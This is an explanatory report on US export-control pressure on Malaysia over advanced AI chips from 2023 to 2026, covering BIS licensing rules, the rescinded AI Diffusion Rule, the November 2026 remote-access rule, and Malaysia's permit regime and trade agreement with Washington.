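# US export-control pressure on Malaysia over AI chips, 2023 to 2025

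## Why did Washington begin to worry about AI chips in Malaysia?

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China. AI chips are high-performance processors for training and running AI models, and the best known come from the American company Nvidia. Exports to Malaysia needed no such licence. Companies there were buying the chips for a fast-growing number of data centres, many of which had Chinese customers. Officials in Washington came to fear that China would end up using the chips or their computing power. In the dispute that followed, Washington abandoned one rule in May 2025 and drafted another that it never published. The dispute led to a licence requirement for Malaysia that took effect on 19 November 2026.

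### How American law follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. An export licence is the government's permission for a particular shipment, and most goods don't need one. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports*, an exporter has to know what the item is, its final destination, who will use it, and for what purpose. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items and a chart of countries. If the chart has an "X" where the reason for controlling an item meets a country's row, the shipment needs a licence.

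A second set of rules applies based on the buyer or the use, whatever the destination country. The Entity List, for instance, names foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. So a chip that could be exported freely to a given country may still need a licence because of the company receiving it.

US export controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and handing it to someone else within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either can require a licence from BIS. Under the guidance, an American item stays subject to the regulations "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold." US law therefore covers a server that a firm in Johor, Malaysia's southernmost mainland state, buys second-hand from a dealer in Singapore, just as it covers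 one shipped directly from California. The regulations also cover some goods made abroad with American technology or software, which matters because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's leading chips.

BIS can fine a company that breaks these rules or bar it from receiving American exports. Being barred is probably the greater threat to a data-centre operator that needs a new generation of Nvidia chips every year or two.

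### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The US first restricted China's ability to buy advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security added them to its control list (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The agency said China could use the chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and run autonomous systems. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

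The 2022 rule had two gaps. It defined controlled chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia designed versions for China that stayed below the speed threshold, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained. The licence requirement also depended on whether the chips were going to China or Macau, so a Chinese company could generally still have them delivered to a subsidiary elsewhere.

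BIS revised the controls a year later, with effect from 17 November 2023. In the new rule, it cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and were using and running data centres outside China that held them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS wanted to stop controlled goods from being diverted to forbidden buyers, places or uses through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC". It named no country in that passage. Data centres were not the main problem at the time. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relayed findings that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained restricted chips both by smuggling and by renting them through the cloud, and put the number of such chips already in China at 40,000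 to 50,000.

The revision dropped the data-exchange test and measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a figure built from the number of operations a chip performs each second and the bit length of those operations. The strictest category took in data-centre chips with

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a "performance density" (computing power relative to the chip's size) of 5.92 or more.

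The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power. The new rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, as well as the A800 and H800 it had made for China, according to The Investor's *US restricts China’s access to some NVIDIA chips, Vietnam consequently impacted*.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, drawn from groups it maintains for national-security concerns, missile proliferation and US arms embargoes, with exceptions for close partners. For countries under an arms embargo, BIS applied a presumption of denial, which means it refuses applications unless the applicant gives it good reason not to. For the rest it presumed approval, mostly because it wanted to monitor the trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) cites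 "greater visibility for compliance monitoring and enforcement." This second group included Vietnam but not Malaysia, so BIS gained no such view of the chips going to Malaysia.

The rule that did reach Malaysia, usually called the headquarters requirement, concerns buyers. Since November 2023 a supplier has needed a licence to send controlled AI chips to any company that is based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or has an ultimate parent based in one, wherever the company operates. BIS reviews these applications, too, with a presumption of denial. An exception allowed sales of certain less powerful chips to such companies outside those countries, provided that the chips were not ultimately for a military user.

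Outside the listed countries, the headquarters requirement applies only when the supplier has "knowledge", at the time of the shipment or transfer, that the chip is going to a company it covers. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. But BIS expected companies to weigh the information they receive in the normal course of business, not to investigate every customer. It also asked for comments on how to define a company's headquarters and whether suppliers could find out what they would need to know about a foreign buyer.

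### What remained legal, and three ways for China to gain

At the end of 2023, US export controls applied as follows to an ordinary commercial buyer in Malaysia that was not on the Entity List and planned no prohibited use:

| Transaction | US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian or American company buys H100s for its own data centre in Johor | No |
| The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company buys H100s | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
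| A Malaysian company sells its H100s to that subsidiary | Yes, as an in-country transfer, with a presumption of denial |
| A Malaysian company ships its H100s to China | Yes, as a re-export, with a presumption of denial |
| A Malaysian company keeps its H100s and rents their computing power to a customer in China | No |

China could thus gain from chips in Malaysia by three different routes, and the American rules stood in a different relation to each.

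Since October 2022, US law had barred anyone from physically diverting controlled chips from Malaysia to China without a licence, but violations were hard to detect. A chip could enter Malaysia without any application to BIS, so the agency had no record of who would use it or where, and no licence conditions to check against. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that Malaysia required no licence to import AI chips either.

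Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms could generally buy the chips legally until 17 November 2023, when the headquarters requirement took effect. The requirement covers only shipments and transfers from that date on, so it did not affect chips that Chinese subsidiaries had already installed. Its effectiveness also depends on what the supplier knows about the buyer. A company registered in Singapore or Malaysia, with directors of any nationality, may be acting for a Chinese firm without having a Chinese parent company on record.

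The export controls still allowed remote access, meaning the use of computing power in a data centre abroad over a network. The chips do not move or change owners, so there is no chip export to license. A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned BIS that Chinese users could send their computing work to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. The agency replied that it was "also concerned" and was still considering what to do. In the 2023 rule, it only asked cloud companies how they might identify customers developing large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and whether they could comply with know-your-customer rules.

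The 2023 revision was somewhat inconsistent. BIS justified the headquarters requirement as a way to stop Chinese companies from setting up servers in other countries to continue training their AI models. Yet a Chinese company that could no longer buy a thousand H100s for its own building in Johor could rent the same number from a nearby data centre. There is a case for treating renting differently from buying, because the chips' owner can end a rental and the chips stay outside China, where later American rules could still apply to them. But who owns the chips makes little difference to training a model, which was the stated concern.

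### Data centres in Johor

Intel opened an assembly plant in Penang in 1972, and common estimates now give Malaysia about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, in which factories encase chips, connect them and check that they work. This business is separate from the data centres, but it gave American companies a large stake in Malaysia. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim still pointed to their investment when he discussed the American restrictions in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

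Data centres came to Malaysia because Singapore ran short of room for them. Singapore had entered the business early, but the centres strained its scarce land, water and energy, and in 2019 it stopped approving new projects, according to The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). The moratorium lasted until 2022. Johor, just across the strait, has plenty of land, relatively cheap power and good network connections, and the Malaysian government offered tax allowances. *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons, describes the demand as spilling over from Singapore and notes that it continued after Singapore reopened to selected projects.

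By Teoh's figures, data centres rose from RM1.25 billion, or 0.4%, of the investment Malaysia approved in 2021 to RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, in the first half of 2026. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, gave RM123.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including cloud computing. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) put the total since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion. Companies spend approved investment over years, if they spend it at all. Fortune (2025), using figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank, reported more than $10 billion of data-centre investment in Malaysia in 2023 and three times as much in 2024, making it the most attractive market in the world in both years. The boom took off just as the headquarters requirement came into force, and that requirement did not restrict rental.

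Capacity is harder to determine because the published totals mix running sites with unfinished ones. The industry measures it in megawatts, since the power available to a building limits how many servers it can run and cool. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* sets the threshold for a "hyperscale" site, the largest class, at 100 MW.

- For Johor, Fortune reported growth from 10 MW to more than 1,500 MW in the three years to 2024. That almost certainly includes sites not yet running, since the property firm Cushman & Wakefield counted only 1,110 MW in operation there in the first half of 2026, with 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned, as Yaacob (2026), in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*, reported.
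- For the whole country, TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026* gave 1,025 MW in 2025. The property firm JLL expected 2,055 MW by the end of 2026, according to Ong (2026), in *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*.

Tenants quickly took the space in the finished data centers. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that Knight Frank found only 0.7% of Johor's rentable capacity vacant in 2026.

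American and Chinese companies both operate in Malaysia, often in the same places. By Mallesons' count, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google and Oracle had together invested US$23.3 billion. Alibaba Cloud had opened a data centre in Malaysia in the late 2010s to serve local businesses. ByteDance, the Beijing-based owner of TikTok, followed, and now has a presence in Johor at Sedenak Tech Park, which was a textile complex as recently as 2020.

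One company can own a data centre building, another the servers in it, and a third can use those servers. According to a report carried by the business site BeBeez, Bridge Data Centres had 32% of Malaysia's built capacity in December 2024 and DayOne had 29%. The report also described operators leasing one another's services, with DayOne and Oracle working together to serve ByteDance. The headquarters requirement depends on which company receives the chips, so it does not apply when a non-Chinese company owns them and a Chinese company only uses them.

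People in the business estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1,400 megawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, Teoh reported in November 2026. Nobody can check this from public records, because Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some customer information and limits Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, but these are private arrangements. The estimate is also for 2026 and covers all kinds of computing, including an unknown share of ordinary storage, video and shopping traffic that needs no controlled chips. Even if only a modest fraction of the Chinese half were AI work on H100s or their successors, it would involve tens of thousands of chips, since 100 megawatts can run more than fifty thousand of them.

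## What did the US rules and drafts require of chips bound for Malaysia?

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the first US rule that would have limited how many AI chips Malaysia could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. A draft rule on Malaysia and Thailand, which Bloomberg reported that July, stayed unpublished. Until 19 November 2026, an ordinary Malaysian company could in practice still buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence, as it could in 2023.

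### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. BIS argued that advanced AI models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance, but could also bring large benefits in the hands of vetted users. It therefore required a licence to send the most powerful class of AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement for some countries and companies.

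Analysts sorted the countries into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, whose companies could install as many chips as they liked within the group. Tier 3 was China, Macau and the other places under a US arms embargo, where BIS would presume denial. Malaysia fell into Tier 2 with everyone else, including Singapore, India and Switzerland. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains the caps on Tier 2 as an admission that the US couldn't police every buyer. With fewer spare chips in circulation, fewer could reach China.

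BIS set the limits in TPP. To convert them into chips, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, multiplied the H100's advertised 1,978.9 trillion operations a second by their length of 8 bits, which gives about 15,831 TPP per chip. The regulatory text from BIS (2025) then works out as follows for Malaysia:

| Route into Malaysia | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
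| Small orders, without a licence | 26,900,000 per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, all buyers together | 790,000,000 for 2025 to 2027 | about 49,900 |
| The same, if Malaysia gave Washington assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 |
| One company with a "national" authorisation | 1,582,500,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027 | about 100,000, rising to 320,000 |
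| A Tier 1 company with a "universal" authorisation | 7% of its total computing power | depends on the company |

BIS would have presumed approval for ordinary licences until Malaysia reached its national cap, and refused them after that. Just one or two of Johor's larger sites could have used up the cap, which would also have allowed fewer chips each year as chips became more powerful. CSIS calculated that it equalled only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Weaker chips such as the H20, which Nvidia made for China, did not count towards the cap, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

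Small orders did not count towards the cap either, and this was probably the rule's weakest point. Thirty unrelated buyers taking 1,700 chips each could have brought in more than the national cap every year without a licence. The rule made all the subsidiaries of one parent share an allowance, excluded companies with Chinese parents, and required each buyer to sign a statement that the supplier would pass to BIS. But a smuggler with thirty shell companies could still have signed a statement for each. Patel and colleagues thought smugglers who already worked in small quantities would carry on, "albeit with more of a paper trail".

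### Trusted companies, and a worked example

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user". A Malaysian company could seek only the national kind of authorisation, which covered a single country. It would have had to show BIS that

- it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies,
- its data centres met detailed security standards, and
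- it could verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

It would also have had to give BIS a list of its customers and update the list every six months. The text tied eligibility to an arrangement between the two governments, which either side could cancel.

The universal kind was open only to companies based in Tier 1, and let them build in many countries under one authorisation. It came with limits on where they put their chips. Suppose an American cloud company owned chips equal to one million H100s:

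- It had to keep at least half, or 500,000, in the United States.
- It could install at most 25%, or 250,000, outside Tier 1.
- It could install at most 7%, or 70,000, in any one Tier 2 country, such as Malaysia.

These 70,000 chips would not have counted towards Malaysia's national cap, which they exceed by about 40%. One American company could therefore have installed more chips in Malaysia than all the ordinary licensed buyers together. To install 100,000 there, it would have needed to own about 1.43 million worldwide.

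Most big American companies were well within these limits, except in Malaysia. Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's plans there would bring it to the 7% limit and that Oracle's would far exceed it. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in the country. CSIS concluded that the rule would hurt Malaysia more than any other country, because so much of its planned capacity was for AI and so little of that was for the big American companies.

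The rule was less strict than its reputation suggested for Chinese customers who rented computing power. Validated companies needed permission to rent out chips to customers based outside Tier 1 for training the largest models, defined at the time as those taking more than about 10²⁶ operations. At a fairly typical rate of 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, training such a model would take 30,000 H100s over three months. Customers could still rent chips for smaller training jobs, and the rule expressly allowed rental for inference, which means running a model after its training. Patel and colleagues interpreted this as deliberate, because Chinese companies that depended on American clouds would be easy to cut off later.

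### The case for the rule, and the case against

The best argument for the rule was that BIS can't trace chips it has no record of. With a worldwide licence requirement, BIS would have known who was buying large numbers of chips in Malaysia, and the cap would have limited the damage when it was deceived. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, urged the government to bring the rule in promptly, arguing that delay would give China "a window to smuggle chips via third countries."

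The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, warned that the policy could hand strategic markets to rivals, according to *US Imposes AI Export Curbs* (2025) from the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET. Nvidia raised a similar objection. CSIS doubted that Huawei could replace Nvidia in the short term, but expected Tier 2 governments to start looking for ways to depend less on the US.

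A national cap was also a crude way to prevent diversion. It would have restricted honest Malaysian universities along with front companies, and a front company could still have used the small-order exception to buy chips. The licensing and reporting requirements targeted diversion more precisely, and BIS could have imposed them without the cap.

### What Washington dropped in May 2025, and what it left behind

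On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, although CSIS had thought it more likely than not that the Trump administration would keep and expand it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status." BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal rescission and a replacement.

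Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three pieces of guidance that BIS issued the same day. One was about using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's. In another, BIS warned of the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models. The third was about protecting supply chains against diversion.

None of the three required a licence for an ordinary sale to Malaysia, but they raised the risk for careless suppliers, since a company that has had an official warning will find it harder to plead ignorance. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the guidance as imposing additional checks on companies handling AI chips.

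The announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, which stayed on the books for another eighteen months. This put the headquarters requirement in doubt. The 2023 version covered both the strongest AI chips and a weaker controlled class. The AI Diffusion Rule had removed the strongest chips from the requirement because they would need a licence everywhere anyway, but BIS was not enforcing that worldwide licence. On a literal reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor might have needed a licence for mid-range chips and faced no enforceable requirement for H100s.

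BIS almost certainly did not mean to let Chinese subsidiaries buy chips freely, and nothing in its May 2025 announcement suggests that it did. But a supplier's lawyer could reasonably ask which text applied. BIS did not settle the question until it issued guidance dated 31 May 2026, more than a year after it had stopped enforcing the rule.

### The unpublished draft of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. Its sources were anonymous, the text was unfinished, and the department never published it. These are the terms as reported:

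- Exporters would need a licence to send AI chips to either country.
- For some months after publication, companies based in the United States and friendly countries could continue shipping without one.
- Exemptions would prevent disruption to supply chains. This mattered to Malaysia because of its large chip-packaging industry.
- The rule would formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
- It would not set security conditions for data centres abroad.

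TechNave's *U.S. will limit AI chip exports to Malaysia* reported that the draft would give American and allied companies "temporary exemptions or fast-track clearances", and presented it as part of an effort to simplify the Biden-era controls. The article is second-hand and adds little evidence about the draft's terms.

The draft's advantage over the AI Diffusion Rule was that it targeted a specific problem. It would have given BIS a record of purchases in two countries the agency was worried about, and would not have applied to India, Switzerland and dozens of others. However, a smuggler could have moved the paperwork to Indonesia, which the draft did not cover. The reported terms also included nothing to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Johor.

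BIS issued no such rule in 2025. The licence requirement of November 2026 was new, and the rule that imposed it finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Easier sales to China itself

While Malaysia waited, Washington relaxed its policy towards China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, covers Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. For exports of these from the United States to China or Macau, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, if the exporter meets certain conditions. Among other things,

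- an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before they leave,
- shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to American customers, and
- the buyer has to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. It would therefore consider a Beijing company's application for H200s on the merits if the chips were for a data centre in China, but would probably reject an application for the same chips for the company's subsidiary in Johor. The presumption of denial also still applied to re-exports, such as a Malaysian company's sale of its H200s to China.

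This makes more sense if Washington's aim is to decide which chips Chinese companies get, and how many, than if it is to keep such chips away from them. A direct sale requires an application and a test and is subject to a quantity limit, whereas BIS might never learn of a resale from Malaysia. Still, it became harder to argue that an H200 in Chinese hands was dangerous in itself.

Another proposal became public in March 2026. BIS had considered making licensing terms depend on the size of the purchase, according to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai that drew on Bloomberg and other media. Orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have had the lightest terms. By CSIS's conversion, that threshold equals about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders. BIS withdrew the proposal before issuing it.

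### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the promised replacement, took effect on 19 November 2026, a year and a half after the announcement. It contains two controls that matter to Malaysia.

The first now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting colleagues. Chips for companies that are based in the United States, or have their ultimate parent there, are exempt if certain reports are made. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping its Malaysian data centres without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese company operating there can't.

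The second control depends on who a data centre's customers are, wherever in the world the data centre is. BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, a view that the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The new rule therefore controls the chips rather than the rental. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to a company of the kind the headquarters requirement covers.

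That threshold is equal to about 758 H100s. If a Malaysian operator plans to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company, the total is 15.8 million TPP and its supplier needs a licence. BIS will judge these applications case by case. The control also reaches chips already in place:

- If a data centre later begins to supply this much computing power to such a company, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must obtain a licence.
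- Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Otherwise they risk being cut off from future exports.

BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it judged that they don't pose the same threat. This could matter a great deal in Malaysia, where ByteDance, whose TikTok app relies on recommendations, is a major customer. But a data-centre operator can't easily tell what a tenant is computing, and the same chips can serve a video feed and train a language model on the same day.

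The table compares the rule with what Bloomberg's sources had described sixteen months earlier.

| | July 2025 draft, as reported | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries needing a licence | Malaysia and Thailand | Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil |
| American companies | No licence for some months | No licence, if the reporting conditions are met |
| Companies from other friendly countries | No licence for some months | Licence needed |
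| Remote access by Chinese companies | No control reported | Licence needed above 12,000,000 TPP |
| AI Diffusion Rule | To be rescinded | Rescinded |
| Status | Never published | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The new rule therefore covers more than the draft did. It is also much stricter on rental than the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a Chinese company rent thousands of chips in Malaysia for most purposes. BIS calls the remote-access control "a logical extension of existing controls", and it narrows the gap that the 2023 rules left between buying and renting.

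The exclusion for American companies is harder to defend as a security measure. Washington has a valid reason to treat them differently, because it can supervise and punish them more easily than foreign companies, but the exclusion also gives them an advantage over their competitors in Malaysia. Patel and colleagues had made the same complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule, which they called "effectively regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

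Enforcement still depends heavily on what companies know about their customers, but BIS has demanded more of companies since 2023. It now requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. It has also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export-control system.

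## How did Malaysia respond while keeping ties with both the United States and China?

Malaysia's government repeatedly promised to stop illegal re-exports of AI chips, but it avoided telling data centres to turn away all Chinese customers. It had good reasons not to choose sides. The United States is Malaysia's largest export market, and it was also the largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion in approved projects. China and Singapore followed with around RM38 billion each, as Mustaffa reported.

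### January 2025: waiting for the new administration

Three days after the AI Diffusion Rule came out, Liew Chin Tong, a deputy minister at the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), said it should not affect Malaysia's existing data centres. The government would study the rule, talk to companies and approach the incoming Trump administration, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Malaysia’s data centres unaffected by US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). This was a reasonable response because Washington might drop the rule before anyone had to comply with it, and it later did.

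Companies disagreed about the likely damage. *US Imposes AI Export Curbs; Malaysia Designated As Tier 2 Nation* (Kamel, 2025) reports that Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysian Semiconductor Industry Association, complained of conflicting requirements for buying AI chips. YTL Power, a Malaysian company building data centres with Nvidia, expected no effect on its operations because the US rule favoured the big American cloud companies.

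RHB Investment Bank was more worried. It expected the rule to hold back investment in the short to medium term, according to TechNode Global's summary of its note. It thought co-location providers, which rent space and power to tenants who bring their own servers, would lose most, especially those with Chinese links or customers. RHB estimated that co-location made up about 70% of Malaysia's data-centre capacity, including unfinished sites. But it also thought Trump might weaken the rule, and expected little direct effect on Malaysian technology firms.

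### Nvidia shipments and Huawei servers

In March 2025 the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to "monitor every shipment" involving Nvidia chips. The Americans wanted to be sure that servers reached the intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship", according to The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Tengku Zafrul had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules.

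Malaysia had little to lose by agreeing to Washington's request to stop chips being smuggled out of the country. The smuggling was already illegal under American law, and stopping it would not affect Chinese companies that used data centres in Johor. Carrying out the request was harder because, without an import licence requirement, Malaysian officials had no list of shipments to start from.

The second episode involved Chinese chips. On 19 May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said that Malaysia would be the first country to activate a class of servers with Huawei's Ascend AI chips "at national scale". Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units by 2026, and the Chinese company DeepSeek would supply a model, Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2025). Six days earlier, BIS had issued guidance on using advanced Chinese chips.

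David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, shared reports of the speech the next day. He cited it as a justification for repealing the AI Diffusion Rule (Fortune, 2025), presumably because countries that can't buy enough American chips may turn to Huawei. Teo's office retracted the remarks about Huawei. MITI then said that the government had not developed, supported or managed the project, CRN Asia reported in *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification*. The project belonged to a consortium led by Skyvast, with Huawei as a partner. Kamil (2025) reported in *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI* that no one had sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

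The Huawei project was small. Even if each "unit" was a server with eight processors, 3,000 units would hold 24,000 processors, less than half the number of H100s that one 100-megawatt site can run. But the claim of official backing made it awkward. Whether or not Washington asked for the retraction, Malaysia's ministers evidently did not want to defend a national Huawei programme during tariff talks.

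The government did not promise to keep Huawei out, however. In its statement, MITI also reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right to formulate its policies in line with national interests", according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). The government could therefore let private companies deal with Huawei, as long as it did not publicly endorse the deals.

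### The permit requirement of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, ten days after Bloomberg reported the American draft rule on Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) began requiring a Strategic Trade Permit for all exports, transhipments and transits of US-origin high-performance AI chips (The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*). It also warned companies of "secondary sanctions", the penalties a government imposes on foreigners for dealing with people or companies it has sanctioned.

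Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 normally controls goods on an official list. Section 12 is a "catch-all" clause for unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. MITI used it to act quickly while it considered whether to put AI chips on the list. Under the directive, as described in Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) and by the law firm Baker McKenzie, an exporter has to go through these steps:

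1. Check the chip, or the server containing it, against a technical annex. The main category copies the American one and leaves out chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.
2. Consider whether the chips may be used in a "restricted activity", which means supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealing with someone who does.
3. If the exporter knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect such a use, send an AI Chip Assessment form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment.
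4. Wait for the secretariat to reply by email whether the shipment needs a permit.
5. If it does, apply for one, attaching a re-export licence from the chip's country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification.

A company that knowingly breaks the notification rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million. An individual faces a fine of up to RM10 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. Unintentional violations can bring half those penalties.

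MITI's announcement mentioned only American chips, but the directive covers chips of any origin, so a powerful enough Huawei processor would fall under it too. More importantly, the announcement referred to all exports, while the directive requires notice only where the exporter knows or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. The firm Rahmat Lim took that to be the plain meaning of the text but was unsure whether MITI would apply it that way.

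Suppose a dealer in Penang wants to send 200 H100s to a video company in Shenzhen and has no reason to suspect a link to weapons. The dealer needs a re-export licence under American law and will probably not get one. According to MITI's announcement, the dealer also needs a Malaysian permit. But read literally, the directive doesn't require the dealer to file anything unless the chips are already on the official list. Baker McKenzie raised the same doubt about sales to Chinese technology companies.

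Where the permit does apply, it is a useful addition to the American controls because exporters of American chips must first get a re-export licence from BIS to comply with Malaysian law. Malaysian authorities can also prosecute violations that the United States could otherwise punish only from abroad.

The directive covered only chips leaving or passing through the country. It did not introduce an import licence or require data centres to name their users, so it did not affect Chinese companies that rented computing power in Johor.

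### The trade agreement of October 2025

Malaysia was negotiating with the United States over tariffs throughout this period. In April 2025 Trump announced a 24% tariff on Malaysian goods, which he later raised to 25% and then cut to 19%. Malaysia had a lot to lose because it exported goods worth RM198.65 billion to the United States in 2024, including RM56.2 billion of semiconductors, which faced a separate threat of tariffs, according to MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

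Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The text, which the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) reproduces, goes well beyond tariffs. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia would

- "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", through its own regulatory process,
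- make sure that its companies do not "backfill" those controls, which means supplying what American companies no longer may,
- cooperate to restrict its nationals' dealings with organisations on the Entity List, and
- explore a way to review foreign investment for security risks.

In return for Malaysia's firm commitments on AI chips, the United States "may" take the country's cooperation into account when it administers its export controls. The United States did not promise a particular number of chips or an exemption from future rules. Malaysia's main gain from the agreement was relief from tariffs.

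Critics in Malaysia called the deal rushed and lopsided. Hector (2025), a blog post, argued that Article 5.1 effectively ended the country's policy of non-alignment and that Article 5.2 deepened its dependence on Washington. Much of the anger was over what RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, described as a "poison pill" clause that could punish Malaysia for economic agreements with countries such as China. MITI answered the critics article by article.

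| Article | Commitment | MITI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Match American import restrictions on other countries, or agree on a timeline, to address a shared concern | Applies only to shared interests, after discussion, and under Malaysian law |
| 5.2 | Align with American export controls | Only means cooperation on sensitive goods, under Malaysian law |
| 5.3 | If a new preferential trade deal "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail, Washington may end the agreement and restore the April 2025 tariff | Gives Washington no veto and leaves existing agreements alone |

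MITI's argument was strongest on Article 5.3. The clause covers new trade agreements, not ordinary trade or a Chinese company's investment in Johor, and Malaysia could still sign such an agreement if it accepted the consequences. The words "shared economic or national security concern" give some support to the ministry's reading of Article 5.1, although the text does not specify who decides whether a concern is shared.

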